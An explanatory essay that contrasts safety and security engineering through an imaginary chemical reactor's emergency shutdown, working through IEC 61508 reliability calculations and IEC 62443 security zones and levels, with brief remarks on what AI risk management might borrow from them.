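# Safety Engineering and Security Engineering: Two Traditions, Their Integration, and What AI Assurance Should Borrow

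## What safety engineers and security engineers each guard against

Safety engineers work mainly to prevent accidents, in which a part wears out or a designer overlooks a case and people get hurt. Security engineers work to prevent attacks, in which somebody deliberately steals from, corrupts or disables a system. The two disciplines grew up in different industries, with their own standards and habits of thought, and for decades most engineers needed only one of them. In *Safety and Security Co-Analyses*, a review of methods that treat both together, Lisova, Šljivo and Čaušević attribute the current interest in combining them to connectivity. Once a dangerous machine is connected to a network, an intruder can cause the same accident that the safety engineer worked to prevent. Developers and regulators of AI systems now borrow from both disciplines.

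### A reactor and its emergency shutdown

A chemical plant might react two liquids in a closed vessel, giving off heat. The vessel normally runs at 150 °C. Above about 200 °C, the reaction produces heat faster than the cooling jacket can remove it, the pressure climbs, and the vessel may burst. The plant therefore has an emergency shutdown, separate from the computer that normally runs the process. When two of three temperature sensors read above 180 °C, a small dedicated computer, the safety controller, cuts the power to two feed valves, one behind the other in the supply pipe, and springs push both shut. Either valve alone can stop the feed, and without feed the reaction dies down.

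Engineers call this kind of action a safety function. A hazard is a potential source of harm, usually a state of the system that can lead to an accident. Here, the hazard is an overheating vessel with the feed still flowing. The plant is imaginary and its figures are round. The temperature passes 180 °C about once in ten years, the shutdown fails on one in 500 of those occasions, and a burst vessel kills two people.

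The shutdown can fail in three ways. One is a random hardware fault, such as a feed valve sticking open because its stem has corroded. Nobody can say when this will happen, but plants keep records of many valves, so the average rate can be measured. Here it is once in fifty years for each valve. The second valve is there because two independent valves will seldom be stuck at the same moment. It helps much less if dirt in the feed fouls both valves, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

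Suppose that both valves work perfectly, but an engineer typed 280 instead of 180 as the trip temperature. The shutdown will fail every time. This is a systematic fault, a flaw in specification, design, software or procedure that causes failure whenever its triggering conditions occur, and adding a second valve does not prevent it. Some systematic faults are harder to spot than a typing error. *Critical System Properties* (Rushby, 1993), a survey of the engineering traditions behind critical computers, describes a program that checks a nuclear plant's readings one by one and marks those beyond their limits as "tripped". If every reading starts unmarked and the program stalls halfway through, it may never reach a dangerous one, and the plant keeps running. A better program starts with every reading marked as tripped and clears each one only after checking it. If that program stalls, the plant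 shuts down unnecessarily, which costs money but hurts nobody. An unreliable system can therefore still be safe, and Rushby stresses that a reliable one can be dangerous if it perfectly meets a wrong specification.

The remaining possibility is that an intruder gains access to the safety controller, maliciously changes 180 to 280, and makes the operators' screen keep showing 180. The number in the controller's memory is the same one the careless engineer typed, but the intruder chose it deliberately and hid it. An intruder who also controls the process computer can turn off the cooling that same night instead of waiting ten years for the temperature to rise. *If It Is Not Secure, It Is Not Safe* (StJohn-Green, 2019) cites the first reported cyber-attack on a safety instrumented system, the industry's name for shutdown equipment like this, as proof that such equipment needs security measures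 for the argument for its safety to hold.

Redundancy also works poorly against attackers. Menon and Vidalis, in *Towards the Resolution of Safety and Security Conflicts*, point out that a malicious agent can undermine even diverse backup systems, because the threat is deliberate, not random. At the reactor, one controller operates both valves, so an intruder who takes over the controller can operate both.

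The line between a systematic fault and a malicious action is sometimes unclear. A technician who wires around the shutdown to stop false alarms acts deliberately but means no harm. Safety engineers would usually treat this as a flaw in procedure, though a security engineer might well call the technician an insider threat. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) acknowledges a similar grey area, in which users provoke a system into misbehaving out of curiosity or for fun.

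### Expected harm and the worst case

An accident does not react to the defence. Corrosion does not move to the second valve because somebody has replaced the first, and so the records of past failures remain a fair guide to future ones. This lets safety engineers add up harm in proportion to how often it happens. They look for a design that makes the following sum small:

R(d) = Σᵢ fᵢ(d) × cᵢ

In this formula, d is the design, i runs over the possible accidents, fᵢ(d) is how often accident i happens per year under that design, and cᵢ is the harm it does. R(d) is the expected harm per year. For the reactor, the temperature runs high 0.1 times a year and the shutdown fails on 1 occasion in 500, which gives 0.0002 bursts a year, or one every 5,000 years. With two deaths per burst, the expected harm is 0.0004 deaths a year. A better valve or more frequent testing lowers this figure, and any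 reduction counts. The safety standard IEC 61508 turns such calculations into graded targets called safety integrity levels.

The sum is only as accurate as its frequencies, which are known much more reliably for valves than for software. Rushby explains that a software fault always causes a failure when its triggering conditions arise, but those conditions arise more or less at random, so software can be said to have a failure rate. Very low rates are hard to measure, because testers must run a system for roughly n hours without a failure to show that it will probably run for n hours before its first one. For a rate of one failure in a billion hours, which some aircraft functions require, that means about 114,000 years of running.

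Calculated figures can also mislead. Rushby cites a weapon whose release required many independent code sequences. Its analysts concluded that the chance of an accidental release was below 1 in 2⁴²⁹, but a single stuck bit in the processor would have made every comparison succeed.

An attacker does react. Security engineers therefore look for a design that keeps the largest possible loss small:

W(d) = max L(d, a), over all attacks a in A

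L(d, a) is the loss when attack a meets design d, and A is the set of attacks available to the attacker. The threat model fixes A by specifying who may attack, with what access, skill and resources, and for what purpose. Without a threat model the formula is useless, because an attacker with enough explosives can burst the vessel whatever its design. IEC 62443, the security standard for industrial control systems, grades protection into security levels by the capability of the attacker it must withstand.

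The two formulas can rank the same flaw at opposite ends of the list. Qi and colleagues point out that an accident that would happen by chance once in a million times may happen every time if an attacker controls the trigger. Suppose the safety controller freezes when it receives one particular sequence of sensor readings, and that sequence occurs by chance in one of every million occasions when the temperature runs high. The temperature runs high 0.1 times a year, so the flaw will burst the vessel once in ten million years. That hardly matters beside the existing rate of once in 5,000 years, and a safety engineer with a limited budget would fix something else. But an attacker who can send false readings to the controller will send that sequence on the first attempt. The flaw therefore goes to the top of the list if the threat model includes such an attacker, and drops off it if the sensor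 cables run through locked conduits and the threat model covers only intruders from the internet.

Partial improvements also count differently in safety and security. Suppose an intruder can reach the safety controller from either an engineer's workstation or a contractor's laptop. Securing the workstation does not change W(d), because the intruder can still use the laptop to burst the vessel. For the same reason, as Qi and colleagues observe of AI security research, one successful adaptive attack (one designed with knowledge of the defence) can largely discredit a defence, even one that stopped every earlier attack.

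In practice, the two disciplines overlap more than their formulas suggest. Safety engineers also reason from the worst case. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) mentions the civil aviation rule that no single fault may lead to a catastrophic condition, however rare the fault. Designers of fault-tolerant computers sometimes assume that a broken part may behave in any way, even sending different values to different listeners. This assumption reduces the number of failures a design can survive. According to Rushby, a computer with four channels can survive one such unrestricted failure or, arranged differently, three channels that stop. Security engineers also make some judgement about likelihood when they draw up a threat model, because they ask whether anyone would bother with a given attack. The disciplines still differ in that the failure frequency a safety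 engineer estimates would stay the same if an attacker could read the design.

### Which way the harm travels

So far we have distinguished safety from security by whether harm is accidental or intentional. Many engineers distinguish them by the direction of harm instead. In the classical usage of critical systems, as Bloomfield and Rushby put it, safety concerns harm that a system may do to its environment, and security concerns harm that the environment may do to the system. The two definitions classify most, but not all, events at the plant the same way.

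| Event at the plant | By cause | By direction of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Both valves stick and the vessel bursts | Safety | Safety |
| A rival copies the product recipe from the process computer | Security | Security |
| An intruder disables the shutdown and the vessel bursts | Security | Safety |
| Lightning burns out the safety controller while the vessel stands empty | Safety | Security |

The intruder is the important case. Qi and colleagues treat it as a chain in which the attack first breaks a property of the system (a security failure) and the system then harms the people around it (a safety failure). That description is reasonable, but it does not settle who should have prevented the harm. A safety team that defines its work by accidents can say that intruders are not its business, while a security team that thinks of its work as protecting computers and data may never learn that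 changing one number in the controller could kill two people.

Some system-safety engineers count any unplanned loss as an accident, whatever its cause, which makes security a part of safety. Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet (2010), in *The SEMA referential framework*, found that the meanings of "safety" and "security" vary considerably by context, and proposed a scheme for stating which meaning an author intends. Cause is the more useful distinction for choosing a method, because whether to add up frequencies or search for the worst case depends on whether someone is choosing the failure. Direction is more useful for deciding how much a failure matters, and to whom.

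### Where the two traditions came from

System safety took shape in American military and aerospace programmes after the Second World War, where learning from trial and error was too dangerous. In the 1960s, engineers on the Minuteman missile used fault tree analysis to reduce the risk of an accidental launch. This method works backwards from an unwanted event to the combinations of causes that could produce it. The nuclear industry relied on protection systems, separate equipment that monitors a few readings and can shut the plant down. Many other techniques began in chemical plants and oil refineries, according to London's Gresham College. These plants were then fairly simple, with hand-operated valves and pressure gauges, and the usual problem was a corroded pipe or a sticking valve. Safety depended on the reliability of individual parts, so engineers counted part failures.

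Computer security began with a different worry, which was that people sharing a military computer might see secrets they weren't cleared to see. The best-known early answer, the Bell–La Padula model, has two rules. A program may read only data classified at or below its own level, and it may write only to data at or above that level. The second rule stops a program run by a general from quietly copying secrets into a file that any private can open. Security engineers later also worried about covert channels, in which one program signals secrets to another by, say, filling and emptying a shared disk in a pattern. This tradition put preventing disclosure first and gave less attention to the correctness of data, as Rushby notes. A reactor needs the opposite priority, because it is much more important to control who can change the trip temperature than who can read it.

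Neither side paid much attention to the other. Rushby knew of no secure system whose designers had used hazard analysis. Paul (2015) writes in *On The Meaning Of Security For Safety (S4S)* that safety engineering traditionally leaves out malevolent behaviour. According to Menon and Vidalis, safety engineers commonly assumed that an air gap (complete separation from outside networks) or the obscurity of specialised software would keep intruders out.

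*On the Meaning of Safety and Security* (1992), by Alan Burns, John McDermid and John Dobson, was an early attempt to compare the two fields. It distinguishes them by how directly a failure does harm. A system is safety-critical if its failure could hurt people immediately, and security-critical if its failure could help somebody else to hurt them. At the plant, the safety controller is safety-critical. The server that checks engineers' passwords is security-critical, since its failure injures nobody until an intruder exploits it. The definition usefully allows a component to be both, as the safety controller would be if an intruder could use it to reach the rest of the plant.

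### One word for two ideas

English has separate words for safety and security, but Chinese uses *anquan* for both and Russian uses *bezopasnost*. Spiekermann lists German, Spanish, Portuguese and Swedish among the languages that often do the same. Qi and colleagues explain that this mattered in nuclear diplomacy because the United States could share safety techniques with other countries more readily than security techniques, whose details might expose weaknesses at its own sites. Negotiators therefore had to specify which of the two they meant.

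*Safety Versus Security*, a blog post with examples from Spanish, warns that managers may refuse to fund security because *seguridad*, which means both safety and security, already has a budget, even though that budget pays for safety. Zhao (2026), in *此安全非彼安全* ("Not All *anquan* Is the Same"), worries that the Chinese word *anquan*, which also covers both, could weaken reviews. Zhao imagines a self-driving car whose makers argue that they have dealt with every hazard they identified. An attacker then slips in a software update that changes how the car perceives obstacles. If the documents call both matters *anquan* problems, reviewers may ask whether the list of hazards is complete and never ask for a threat model. Zhao would keep *anquan* for safety and use *anbao*, a word familiar from guarding and protection, for security, but leave the official names of laws and standards unchanged.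 The example is hypothetical, and nobody has measured how many reviews go wrong in this way. A second word would make the distinction easier to record in a document, but it might not settle where the boundary lies, since English-speaking engineers already have two words and still disagree about it.

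## Setting a target for accidental failure under IEC 61508

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electrical, electronic and programmable equipment that performs safety functions. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published it in 1998 and revised it in 2010. Several industries have derived their own standards from it. Chemical plants mostly follow one of these, IEC 61511, which refers back to IEC 61508 for software, according to *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016*.

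The standard covers a safety function from concept to decommissioning. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), the draft of a third edition, calls this the overall safety lifecycle. Engineers define what they are protecting, analyse its hazards, write safety requirements and allocate them to particular systems. They plan the testing and maintenance, then build the systems, install them and check them against the requirements. Operation, modification and decommissioning follow. Each phase produces documents for the next, and engineers who modify a system must return to the earliest phase the change affects. If a chemist wants to run a hotter recipe in the reactor, the team has to reopen the hazard analysis before raising the trip temperature.

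### From a hazard to a required reliability

The team starts by identifying hazards, often by applying guide words such as "more", "less" and "reverse" to each flow and temperature. At the reactor, "less cooling" means the vessel could overheat while the feed is still flowing. The team must also consider foreseeable malicious action at this stage, though IEC 61508 leaves protection against it to other standards.

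Without its shutdown system, the reactor would suffer 0.1 bursts and 0.2 deaths a year if every high temperature burst the vessel. The plant may not claim that its ordinary process computer fails dangerously less often than 10⁻⁵ times an hour, or about once in eleven years, unless that computer also meets IEC 61508. This limit prevents a plant from justifying a cheap shutdown system by claiming that its process computer almost never lets the temperature rise.

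Somebody must then decide how much risk is tolerable. IEC 61508 gives no figure, because the answer depends on the industry, the law and what the public will accept. Suppose the reactor's owner and the regulator settle on 0.0005 deaths a year from this hazard. With two deaths per burst, that allows 0.00025 bursts a year, or one every 4,000 years.

Getting from 0.1 bursts a year to 0.00025 means reducing the risk by a factor of 400. The team can share this reduction among several protections. A relief valve that safely vented the vessel nine times out of ten would provide a factor of 10 and leave the shutdown only 40 to find, provided that the two did not fail together. The imaginary plant has no such valve, so the shutdown must provide the whole reduction. In Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?*, a note from a maker of industrial controllers,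 the calculation needs only the demand rate d and the tolerable accident rate h:

required PFDavg = h / d = 0.00025 / 0.1 = 2.5 × 10⁻³

PFDavg is the average probability that a safety function fails when it is called on. The shutdown may fail on one occasion in 400, and that number corresponds to a grade in the standard's table of safety integrity levels (SILs).

| Level | Low demand: PFDavg | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
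|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The reactor's shutdown needs SIL 2. It belongs in the middle column because the plant needs it no more than once a year, the limit for low demand according to HSE, Britain's safety regulator. A car's brakes belong in the right-hand column because the driver uses them so often that a dangerous failure leads almost immediately to an accident, so the failure rate is in effect the accident rate. The two scales differ by a factor of 10,000, roughly the number of hours in a year, so they give the same target for a function that the plant needs once a year. No single electronic system may claim a figure lower than the lowest in the table, because IEC considers that the limit of what complex equipment can now achieve.

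### What the valves achieve

A valve that closes by itself reduces the plant's production but endangers no one. A valve that sticks open is dangerous, but it has no effect until the temperature rises, so nobody notices it. Engineers call this a dangerous undetected failure and test for it. For the reactor's feed valves, the rate λ of such failures is 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, or about one in fifty years. The plant tests both valves once a year, so the test interval T is 8,760 hours.

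Just after a test, a valve almost certainly works. The chance that it has stuck then climbs steadily to about λT, or 1.8%, just before the next test. The temperature may run high at any time of year, so the plant needs the average, which is half the final value:

PFDavg ≈ λT/2 = 8.8 × 10⁻³

Lundteigen and Rausand explain in *Calculation of PFD using RBD* that this is also the average share of time the valve is out of action. It comes to 77 hours a year.

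With two valves, the feed keeps flowing only if both stick. If they fail independently, the chance of this at time t after a test is (λt)², which averages (λT)²/3 over the year. (Multiplying the two separate averages would give (λT)²/4, which is too low because the chance of being stuck rises for both valves as the next test approaches.) The average is 1.0 × 10⁻⁴, which would make two valves 86 times better than one.

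But dirt in the feed can foul both valves at once. To allow for this, engineers usually assume that a share β of each valve's failures comes from causes that disable both. These common-cause failures behave like one extra component whose failure defeats the whole pair, so they follow the one-valve formula. With β = 0.1:

PFDavg ≈ ((1−β)λT)²/3 + βλT/2 = 0.8 × 10⁻⁴ + 8.8 × 10⁻⁴ = 9.6 × 10⁻⁴

The second term makes up 91% of the total. Because one failure in ten has a shared cause, the second valve improves protection by a factor of about nine instead of 86. A third valve would hardly help, since it would remove most of the first term but leave the second unchanged. Testing every six months would halve the second term, and a filter that kept dirt away from both valves would reduce it by preventing some of the shared failures.

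If the temperature rises too high once in ten years, a vessel protected by a single valve would burst about once in 1,100 years (8.8 × 10⁻⁴ times a year). With the pair of valves, it would burst about once in 10,000 years (9.6 × 10⁻⁵ times a year).

On these figures the pair is just inside the SIL 3 band. But the level applies to the whole safety function, and the sensors and the controller can fail too. If each temperature sensor has a dangerous undetected failure rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour and the same β, the two-out-of-three arrangement adds 5.0 × 10⁻⁴. If the controller adds another 5.4 × 10⁻⁴, the total is 2.0 × 10⁻³, the plant's familiar one failure in 500, which meets the target of one in 400. With a single valve the total would be 9.8 × 10⁻³. That is still in the SIL 2 band, so an engineer who checked only the band would miss that it allows a burst about every 1,000 years, four times as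 often as the owner agreed to.

### How good the inputs are

The calculation for the pair depends most on β, which engineers have often guessed. In *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations and sorted the failures by cause. They suggested a β of 12% for shutdown valves, up from 5% in the industry's data handbook, and 15% for sensors such as pressure and temperature transmitters, up from 6%. They concluded that earlier predictions for redundant systems may have been too optimistic.

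| Feed valves | β | PFDavg | Band |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | – | 8.8 × 10⁻³ | SIL 2 |
| Two | 0 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | SIL 3 |
| Two | 0.05 | 5.3 × 10⁻⁴ | SIL 3 |
| Two | 0.1 | 9.6 × 10⁻⁴ | SIL 3 |
| Two | 0.12 | 1.1 × 10⁻³ | SIL 2 |
| Three | 0.1 | 8.8 × 10⁻⁴ | SIL 3 |

The pair of valves falls comfortably in SIL 3 with the old handbook figure but in SIL 2 with the field figure. With the new values for both valves and sensors, the reactor's whole shutdown would fail about once in 420 demands, which still just meets the target. But an average from six installations may not fit another, since some of the six had no common-cause failures in certain equipment groups and others had many. Hauge and colleagues therefore supply checklists for adjusting β to a plant's design, environment and maintenance.

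The failure rate λ is uncertain as well. Suppose the figure of 2 × 10⁻⁶ comes from two failures in a million valve-hours. That count could easily be low by chance, and the plant can be 90% confident only that the true rate is below 5.3 × 10⁻⁶. At that rate, the valve pair alone would have a PFDavg of 2.9 × 10⁻³, which exceeds the target for the entire shutdown. If the same average came from twenty failures in ten million valve-hours, the 90% limit would be 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ and the shutdown would still meet the target.

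The formulas also assume that each test finds every stuck valve, that repairs make the valve as good as new, and that the plant stops during repairs. Managers may be tempted to keep the plant running instead. Lundteigen and Rausand consider a redundant pair whose undetected failures, excluding common causes, contribute 2.6 × 10⁻⁵. Disconnecting the pair for a month whenever one half needs repair, while production continues, adds 1.5 × 10⁻³, nearly sixty times as much.

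### Limits that the calculation cannot override

A SIL claim requires more than a good PFDavg. The equipment maker ABB's guide to the method also lists architectural constraints and systematic capability as conditions.

Architectural constraints cap the SIL based on the hardware's design, so that a plant cannot claim a high level on optimistic failure data alone. The cap depends on how many faults the hardware can tolerate and on its safe failure fraction, the share of failures that are either harmless or detected automatically. Suppose that half of a feed valve's failures are of this kind. For simple devices with a fraction below 60%, the 2010 edition allows SIL 1 for a single device, SIL 2 for a pair in which either device is enough, and SIL 3 for three in which any one is enough. The single valve is therefore limited to SIL 1 and the pair to SIL 2, although the PFDavg of each is in the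 band one level higher. The limits are mostly one level stricter for complex devices such as the safety controller, whose possible failures nobody can list completely.

A plant with good field records can use an alternative called Route 2H, which does not use the safe failure fraction. A low-demand function then needs no spare device at SIL 2 and one spare at SIL 3. But the engineers must show with 90% confidence that they meet the target, so a plant with only two recorded valve failures would struggle to use this route.

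### Faults that get no failure rate

This arithmetic leaves out mistakes like that of the engineer who typed 280 instead of 180 as the trip temperature. Estimating a rate for such mistakes would require knowing how often engineers make them and how often the checks miss them, on a project that nobody has done before. IEC accepts that the probability of systematic failures, the kind these mistakes cause, "cannot in general be quantified". IEC (2025), its guidance on applying the standard, adds that there is no known way to prove that reasonably complex safety software contains no faults.

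The standard therefore prescribes how people should work. It lists techniques for specifying, designing, programming and testing, and recommends more of them, or more rigorous ones, as the SIL rises. It also requires competent staff, organised safety management and an assessment by somebody independent of the project. At the reactor, a colleague would compare the program with the specification. Before start-up, a tester who had not written the program would send the controller simulated readings of 181 °C from two sensors and check whether both valves shut. With 280 in the memory, the valves would stay open and the tester would find the mistake within a minute.

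Systematic capability grades the result of this work from SC 1 to SC 4. An SC 2 controller was developed rigorously enough to be used in a SIL 2 function, provided that the buyer follows its safety manual. It cannot carry out a SIL 3 function by itself, however reliable its hardware. Two SC 2 controllers can together count as SC 3 if sufficiently independent. Two copies of the same controller would not qualify, because they would contain the same programming errors.

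### Whether a process can justify a number

Many readers find it odd that IEC 61508 lets people claim that a plant meeting every requirement has achieved the numerical target for the whole safety function, even though IEC says that nobody can generally quantify systematic failures. The obvious criticism is that following a process shows effort but doesn't show how often the product fails, since a team may carry out every required review and still miss a fault. If SIL 3 techniques are supposed to produce software that fails a tenth as often as SIL 2 software, somebody should have measured this, but IEC bases the requirements on "experience and judgement".

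Defenders of the standard can reply that the alternatives are worse. Leaving software out of the claim would encourage plants to neglect it, and an invented failure rate would look like a real measurement. The techniques do find faults, and the test with the false reading is worth doing even if nobody can say how much it lowers the risk. This is a convincing defence of the techniques, but the reactor's 2.0 × 10⁻³ is still only an estimate for hardware, and mistakes in the design or program add an unknown amount to it.

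For an emergency shutdown, the plant can do better by testing. If a system has passed n realistic, independent trials without a failure, its probability of failing on demand is below 3/n with 95% confidence. The reactor's target of one in 400 therefore requires 1,200 simulated emergencies, which a computer could feed to the safety controller in a few days. Functions in continuous use are much harder to test this way, as Rushby's figures for aircraft showed. Testing of any length also relies on the testers knowing the right answer. If the reaction ran away at 170 °C instead of 200 °C, a shutdown set to trip at 180 °C would pass every trial but act too late in a real emergency.

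### Evidence from past use

A manufacturer may have no record of how its engineers developed an older product, but plenty of experience of how the product has performed. IEC (2025) includes a separate route to systematic capability, Route 2S, for such "proven in use" equipment. The manufacturer has to show that the same version of the device has worked under similar conditions without dangerous systematic failures, and that users would have reported any failure.

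This evidence is often weaker than it looks. Suppose a thousand copies of the reactor's safety controller have run for three years in similar plants. The manufacturer can advertise 26 million hours of operation, but in nearly all of those hours the temperature was normal and the shutdown logic was not needed. If each plant has one high temperature every ten years on average, there have been about 300 real emergencies. If the controllers responded correctly to all of them, the 3/n rule supports a PFDavg of 10⁻², the weak end of SIL 2. The annual tests add 3,000 more trials, but if they all use the same simple signal, they would miss a fault that appears only under an unusual sequence of readings. A software update would weaken the evidence further, because the operating record comes from the previous version.

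### The third edition

The 2010 edition is still in force. IEC circulated the first full draft of its successor in October 2022, and Ladkin (2022), in *IEC 61508 Committee Draft of Edition 3 published*, predicted on a safety engineers' mailing list that parts of it would make some people very unhappy. National committees received a later draft for voting in early 2025. The catalogue entry from IEC (2026) gives 13 November 2026 as the closing date for the final vote, and in early December it still listed the new edition as in development. The 61508 Association, an industry group, expects publication in early 2027, according to its *Standards Development*.

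The procedure for choosing a SIL hardly changes. For Part 5, which contains the example methods, IEC lists only updated references and alignment with the other parts. The changes to Part 2, on hardware, matter more for the reactor. IEC (2026) adds requirements on common-cause failures, including an annex on how to analyse them. The engineers would have to look for anything that could make both feed valves fail, such as dirt or a shared maintenance mistake, rather than just put β = 0.1 into the formula. In Part 6, IEC (2026) adds guidance on estimating failure rates from field records with confidence intervals, and new ways to estimate β for circuit boards and complex chips.

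Part 2 also gains requirements for diagnostic functions, the automatic checks that detect faults between tests. A diagnostic can itself fail unnoticed, leaving the plant to rely on a check that no longer works. In *Understanding IEC 61508* (2025), the consultancy Gofore hopes that the clearer rules will end arguments with assessors about "diagnostics of diagnostics".

On systematic faults, the new edition distinguishes more clearly between the SIL that a function requires and the systematic capability (SC) that a device has achieved. People often confuse the two when a sales brochure describes a controller as "SIL 3". The edition also sets more detailed requirements for competence, and minimum levels of independence for the people who verify, validate and assess the work. For software, IEC (2026) moves the analysis of failures from the final assessment to the design of the architecture, when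 changes are easier to make. It adds requirements for regression testing, which means repeating earlier tests after a change to check that nothing else has broken. It also extends the rules for reusing existing software to SC 3 and SC 4. IEC (2026) rewrites the guidance on proven-in-use evidence, with new explanations and examples.

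## Setting a target for resistance to attack under IEC 62443

The reactor's shutdown fails by accident about one time in 500, but that figure assumes nobody has tampered with the equipment. *Developing a Combined Lifecycle Management Approach for Both Functional Safety and Security* (Walkington and Sugavanam, 2019) notes that IEC 61511, the chemical industry's safety standard, requires plants to assess the security risks to their shutdown equipment. IEC 62443, a series of standards that IEC publishes jointly with the International Society of Automation (ISA), provides a method for doing this. The series covers the people and procedures that run a control system as well as the computers.

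The series divides the work among several companies, according to ISAGCA's *Security of Industrial Automation and Control Systems*, an overview from ISA's cybersecurity alliance. The asset owner, who operates the plant, is accountable for its security. Product suppliers develop and support the controllers and software. An integrator designs the installation, configures the products and hands over a working system, which a maintenance provider may look after. Suppose the safety controller ships with a default password. The supplier must make the password changeable, the integrator must change it before handover, and the owner must check that no contractor later changes it back. The owner depends on the other companies, so it must write security requirements into its contracts with them.

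### Dividing the reactor into zones

Part 3-2 of the series, IEC's *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2020), sets out the risk assessment. The team first defines the system and finds every way into it. At the reactor, the team lists the safety controller with its sensors and valves, the process computer, the operators' screens, the engineers' workstation and the office network. It also lists the contractor's laptop, which is easy to forget because the contractor plugs it in only a few days a year.

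The team then makes a first assessment of the worst harm an intruder could do if the plant had no protection against attack. The safety engineers have already identified this in their hazard analysis as a burst vessel and two deaths.

Next, the team divides the system into zones, which are groups of assets with common security requirements, and conduits, which are the communication paths between zones. This limits how far an intruder can get, and it saves money because the plant needn't protect everything to the same standard. Under Part 3-2, the team puts business computers, safety equipment, and other control equipment in separate zones. If it cannot separate the safety equipment, it has to treat the whole shared zone as safety-related. Laptops that are connected only temporarily should have their own zone.

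| Zone | Contents | What an intruder there could do |
|---|---|---|
| Office | Email, accounts, planning | Steal data and look for a way into the plant |
| Control | Process computer, operators' screens | Turn off the cooling |
| Engineering | Workstation that programs both controllers | Change the trip temperature |
| Visiting | Contractor's laptop | Change the trip temperature |
| Safety | Safety controller, sensors, feed valves | Disable the shutdown |

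VDMA's *Applied Risk Management for Plant Operators & Asset Owners* (2025), a guide from the German machinery industry's association, works through a similar exercise for a typical factory. It rates each zone by its most critical asset and puts a buffer network between the office and the machines. But it leaves out safety systems and recommends dedicated assessments for plants that have them, so the reactor's owner could not simply copy it.

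### Assessing a threat

The worst case from the first assessment is two deaths, which is not tolerable, so the team examines each zone and conduit in detail before writing down its requirements. If the worst case had been tolerable, the team could have skipped this step.

One threat to the engineering zone is an intruder who sends an infected email to the office, moves from there to the workstation and changes the trip temperature from 180 to 280. The team notes the vulnerabilities that would allow this, such as a shared password, and grades the severity and likelihood on the company's own scales. Suppose it grades the severity as 5 out of 5 and the likelihood, before any countermeasures, as 4 out of 5. The managers accept a risk with a severity of 5 only when its likelihood is 1.

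The team now sets a target security level for the zone, and only then gives credit for existing protection. If a firewall between the office and the plant reduces the likelihood to 3, the team must add countermeasures until the likelihood reaches 1, or ask the managers to accept the remaining risk. The safety engineers worked in the same order when they began with 0.1 bursts a year and no shutdown. However, their 0.1 could come from plant records, while the likelihood of 4 is a judgement, and engineers disagree about whether anyone can make such judgements reliably.

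Part 3-2 leaves the choice of method to the owner. VDMA found that the part gives too little technical detail on how to model threats and estimate likelihood, so it borrowed from other methods. Two competent teams could therefore set different targets for the same reactor.

The last steps are to document the requirements in a specification and have the owner's management sign it. The specification includes drawings of the zones and conduits, the threats the team considered, the tolerable risk and the countermeasures. Management must sign because the specialists who carry out an assessment seldom have the authority to accept a risk of killing somebody.

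### Four grades of attacker

Formally, a security level (SL) measures confidence that a zone is free from vulnerabilities and works as intended. ISAGCA explains that part 3-3, which contains the technical requirements, makes this more concrete by describing the attacker. The last column gives illustrative examples for the reactor.

| Level | Means | Resources | Skills | Motivation | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
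| SL 1 | Casual or accidental violation | – | – | – | An operator opens the wrong menu |
| SL 2 | Simple | Low | Generic | Low | Somebody tries out a downloaded hacking tool |
| SL 3 | Sophisticated | Moderate | Specific to control systems | Moderate | Criminals buy the same safety controller and study it |
| SL 4 | Sophisticated | Extended | Specific to control systems | High | A government team prepares for months |

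The reactor's owner chooses SL 3 for the safety zone. An attacker needs knowledge of control systems to change the trip temperature while the operators' screen keeps showing 180, and SL 2 doesn't cover attackers with that knowledge. The owner doubts that a government would spend months attacking a small plant, so does not choose SL 4. The workstation and the laptop also need SL 3 because either can reprogram the safety controller. SL 2 is enough for the control zone because the shutdown still protects the vessel if somebody turns off the cooling. The office gets SL 1.

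These are target levels (SL-T). A product has a capability level (SL-C), which is the level it can provide if the integrator installs and configures it properly. The running plant has an achieved level (SL-A). A controller with SL-C 3 achieves much less if its factory password is still in place. A plant can also use a controller with SL-C 2 in an SL 3 zone if other measures, such as a locked cabinet and a stricter firewall, compensate.

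Older equipment often needs other parts of the system to protect it. *A Cross-Domain TARA-to-NAC Rule Mapping Methodology* (Medam and Quinelato, 2026) describes controllers that obey commands from any sender and cannot store a credential. It moves the authorisation check to the conduit, so that the network stops an unauthorised command before it reaches the controller.

### Why a level can have seven values

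IEC's *Industrial communication networks* (2013), the current edition of part 3-3, groups its technical requirements under seven foundational requirements. A plant may need strong protection in some of these areas and little in others, so a target can be a vector with one value for each. The reactor's owner refines the safety zone's SL 3 as follows:

| Foundational requirement | Target | What the safety zone needs |
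|---|---|---|
| Identification and authentication control | 3 | Personal accounts, plus a second proof of identity for logins over untrusted networks |
| Use control | 3 | Operators can view the trip temperature, but only certain engineers can change it |
| System integrity | 3 | Cryptographic checks on messages, and automatic alerts about unauthorised changes to settings |
| Data confidentiality | 1 | Only authorised people can read the program |
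| Restricted data flow | 3 | A firewall that blocks everything not expressly allowed and can cut the zone off completely |
| Timely response to events | 2 | Continuous monitoring for break-ins |
| Resource availability | 3 | Limits on network traffic, so that a flood of messages cannot stall the controller |

The target is (3, 3, 3, 1, 3, 2, 3). Confidentiality, the fourth value, is only 1 because reading the trip temperature does no direct harm, although it might help an intruder plan an attack. A uniform SL 3 would make the plant pay for features such as wiping shared memory to prevent leaks, which would do little to keep the vessel from bursting.

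Some requirements apply at every level but still need a safety engineer's judgement. If an attack prevents normal operation, for example, the controller must put its outputs into a state chosen in advance, such as unpowered or held at the last value. At the reactor, cutting the power shuts both feed valves, while holding the last value would keep them open as the temperature climbed. A security specialist who wanted to keep production running might well choose to hold the last value.

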